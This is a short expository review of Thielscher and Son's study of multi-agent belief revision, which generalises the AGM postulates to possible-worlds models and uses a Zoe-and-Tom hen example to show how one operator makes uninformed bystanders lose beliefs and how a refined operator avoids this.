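When there are several agents, what one agent learns affects what the others believe about her. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) generalises the AGM postulates to this setting. Thielscher and Son are interested in planning, for instance by robots that work with people. Planning programs usually store everyone's beliefs in a single possible-worlds model. The standard methods for updating such models work for knowledge, but there is no established way to revise a model when an agent discovers that she was wrong.

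In their theory, the input has the form "agent a comes to believe p", where p is factual, so Moore sentences never arise as inputs. They define expansion so that the learning is private. Suppose Zoe has no view on whether there is a hen, Tom believes that there is none, and each is right about the other's view. To expand by "Zoe believes that there is a hen", one copies the model and removes from the copy all of Zoe's links to worlds without a hen. From the actual world, Zoe's links now lead into the copy, while Tom's lead into the old model. Zoe believes that there is a hen and still believes that Tom thinks there is none. Tom's beliefs are unchanged, so he now wrongly believes that Zoe has no view.

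The generalised Inclusion, Vacuity, Superexpansion and Subexpansion postulates compare only beliefs in factual sentences, so they leave open how anyone's beliefs about other people's beliefs should change. Consistency splits into two postulates. The first requires that the agent who learns something consistent end up with consistent beliefs, and the second requires that everyone else's consistent beliefs stay consistent.

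Thielscher and Son prove that one operator satisfies all these postulates. If the news is compatible with what the agent believes, the operator expands the model with the news. If not, it first replaces the model with one in which nobody believes any factual sentence except tautologies, and then expands that model. Suppose it is common belief between Zoe and Tom that there is a hen, and Zoe alone learns that there is none. Tom loses his belief in the hen too, although he has heard nothing. He also comes to falsely believe that Zoe does not believe the hen is absent.

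This is the forgetful agent that the AGM postulates allow, except that bystanders now lose beliefs too. The generalised postulates protect Tom's beliefs only when the news is compatible with Zoe's beliefs, a condition that has nothing to do with Tom. Adding a postulate that anyone who learns nothing keeps all their factual beliefs would exclude the operator, much as Parikh's condition excludes the forgetful agent.

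The same weakness appears under repeated revision. The operator satisfies the generalised versions of C1, C3 and C4 but not C2, which requires a later input to cancel an earlier one that it contradicts. Suppose Zoe starts with no view on whether there is a hen. If she learns that there is none, Tom keeps his beliefs. If she first learns that there is a hen and then that there is none, the second input contradicts her beliefs, and Tom loses his beliefs.

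Thielscher and Son's more refined operator avoids this forgetting. If the news is compatible with Zoe's beliefs, she rules out the worlds where it is false. If it contradicts them, she changes each world she had left open just enough to make the news true. The other agents notice nothing and keep their beliefs. The second case resembles update more than AGM revision, because it alters each open world separately instead of looking for the most plausible world in which the news is true. A KD45-style possible-worlds model records which worlds each agent leaves open but does not rank those she has ruled out, so it does not determine which of them is most plausible.
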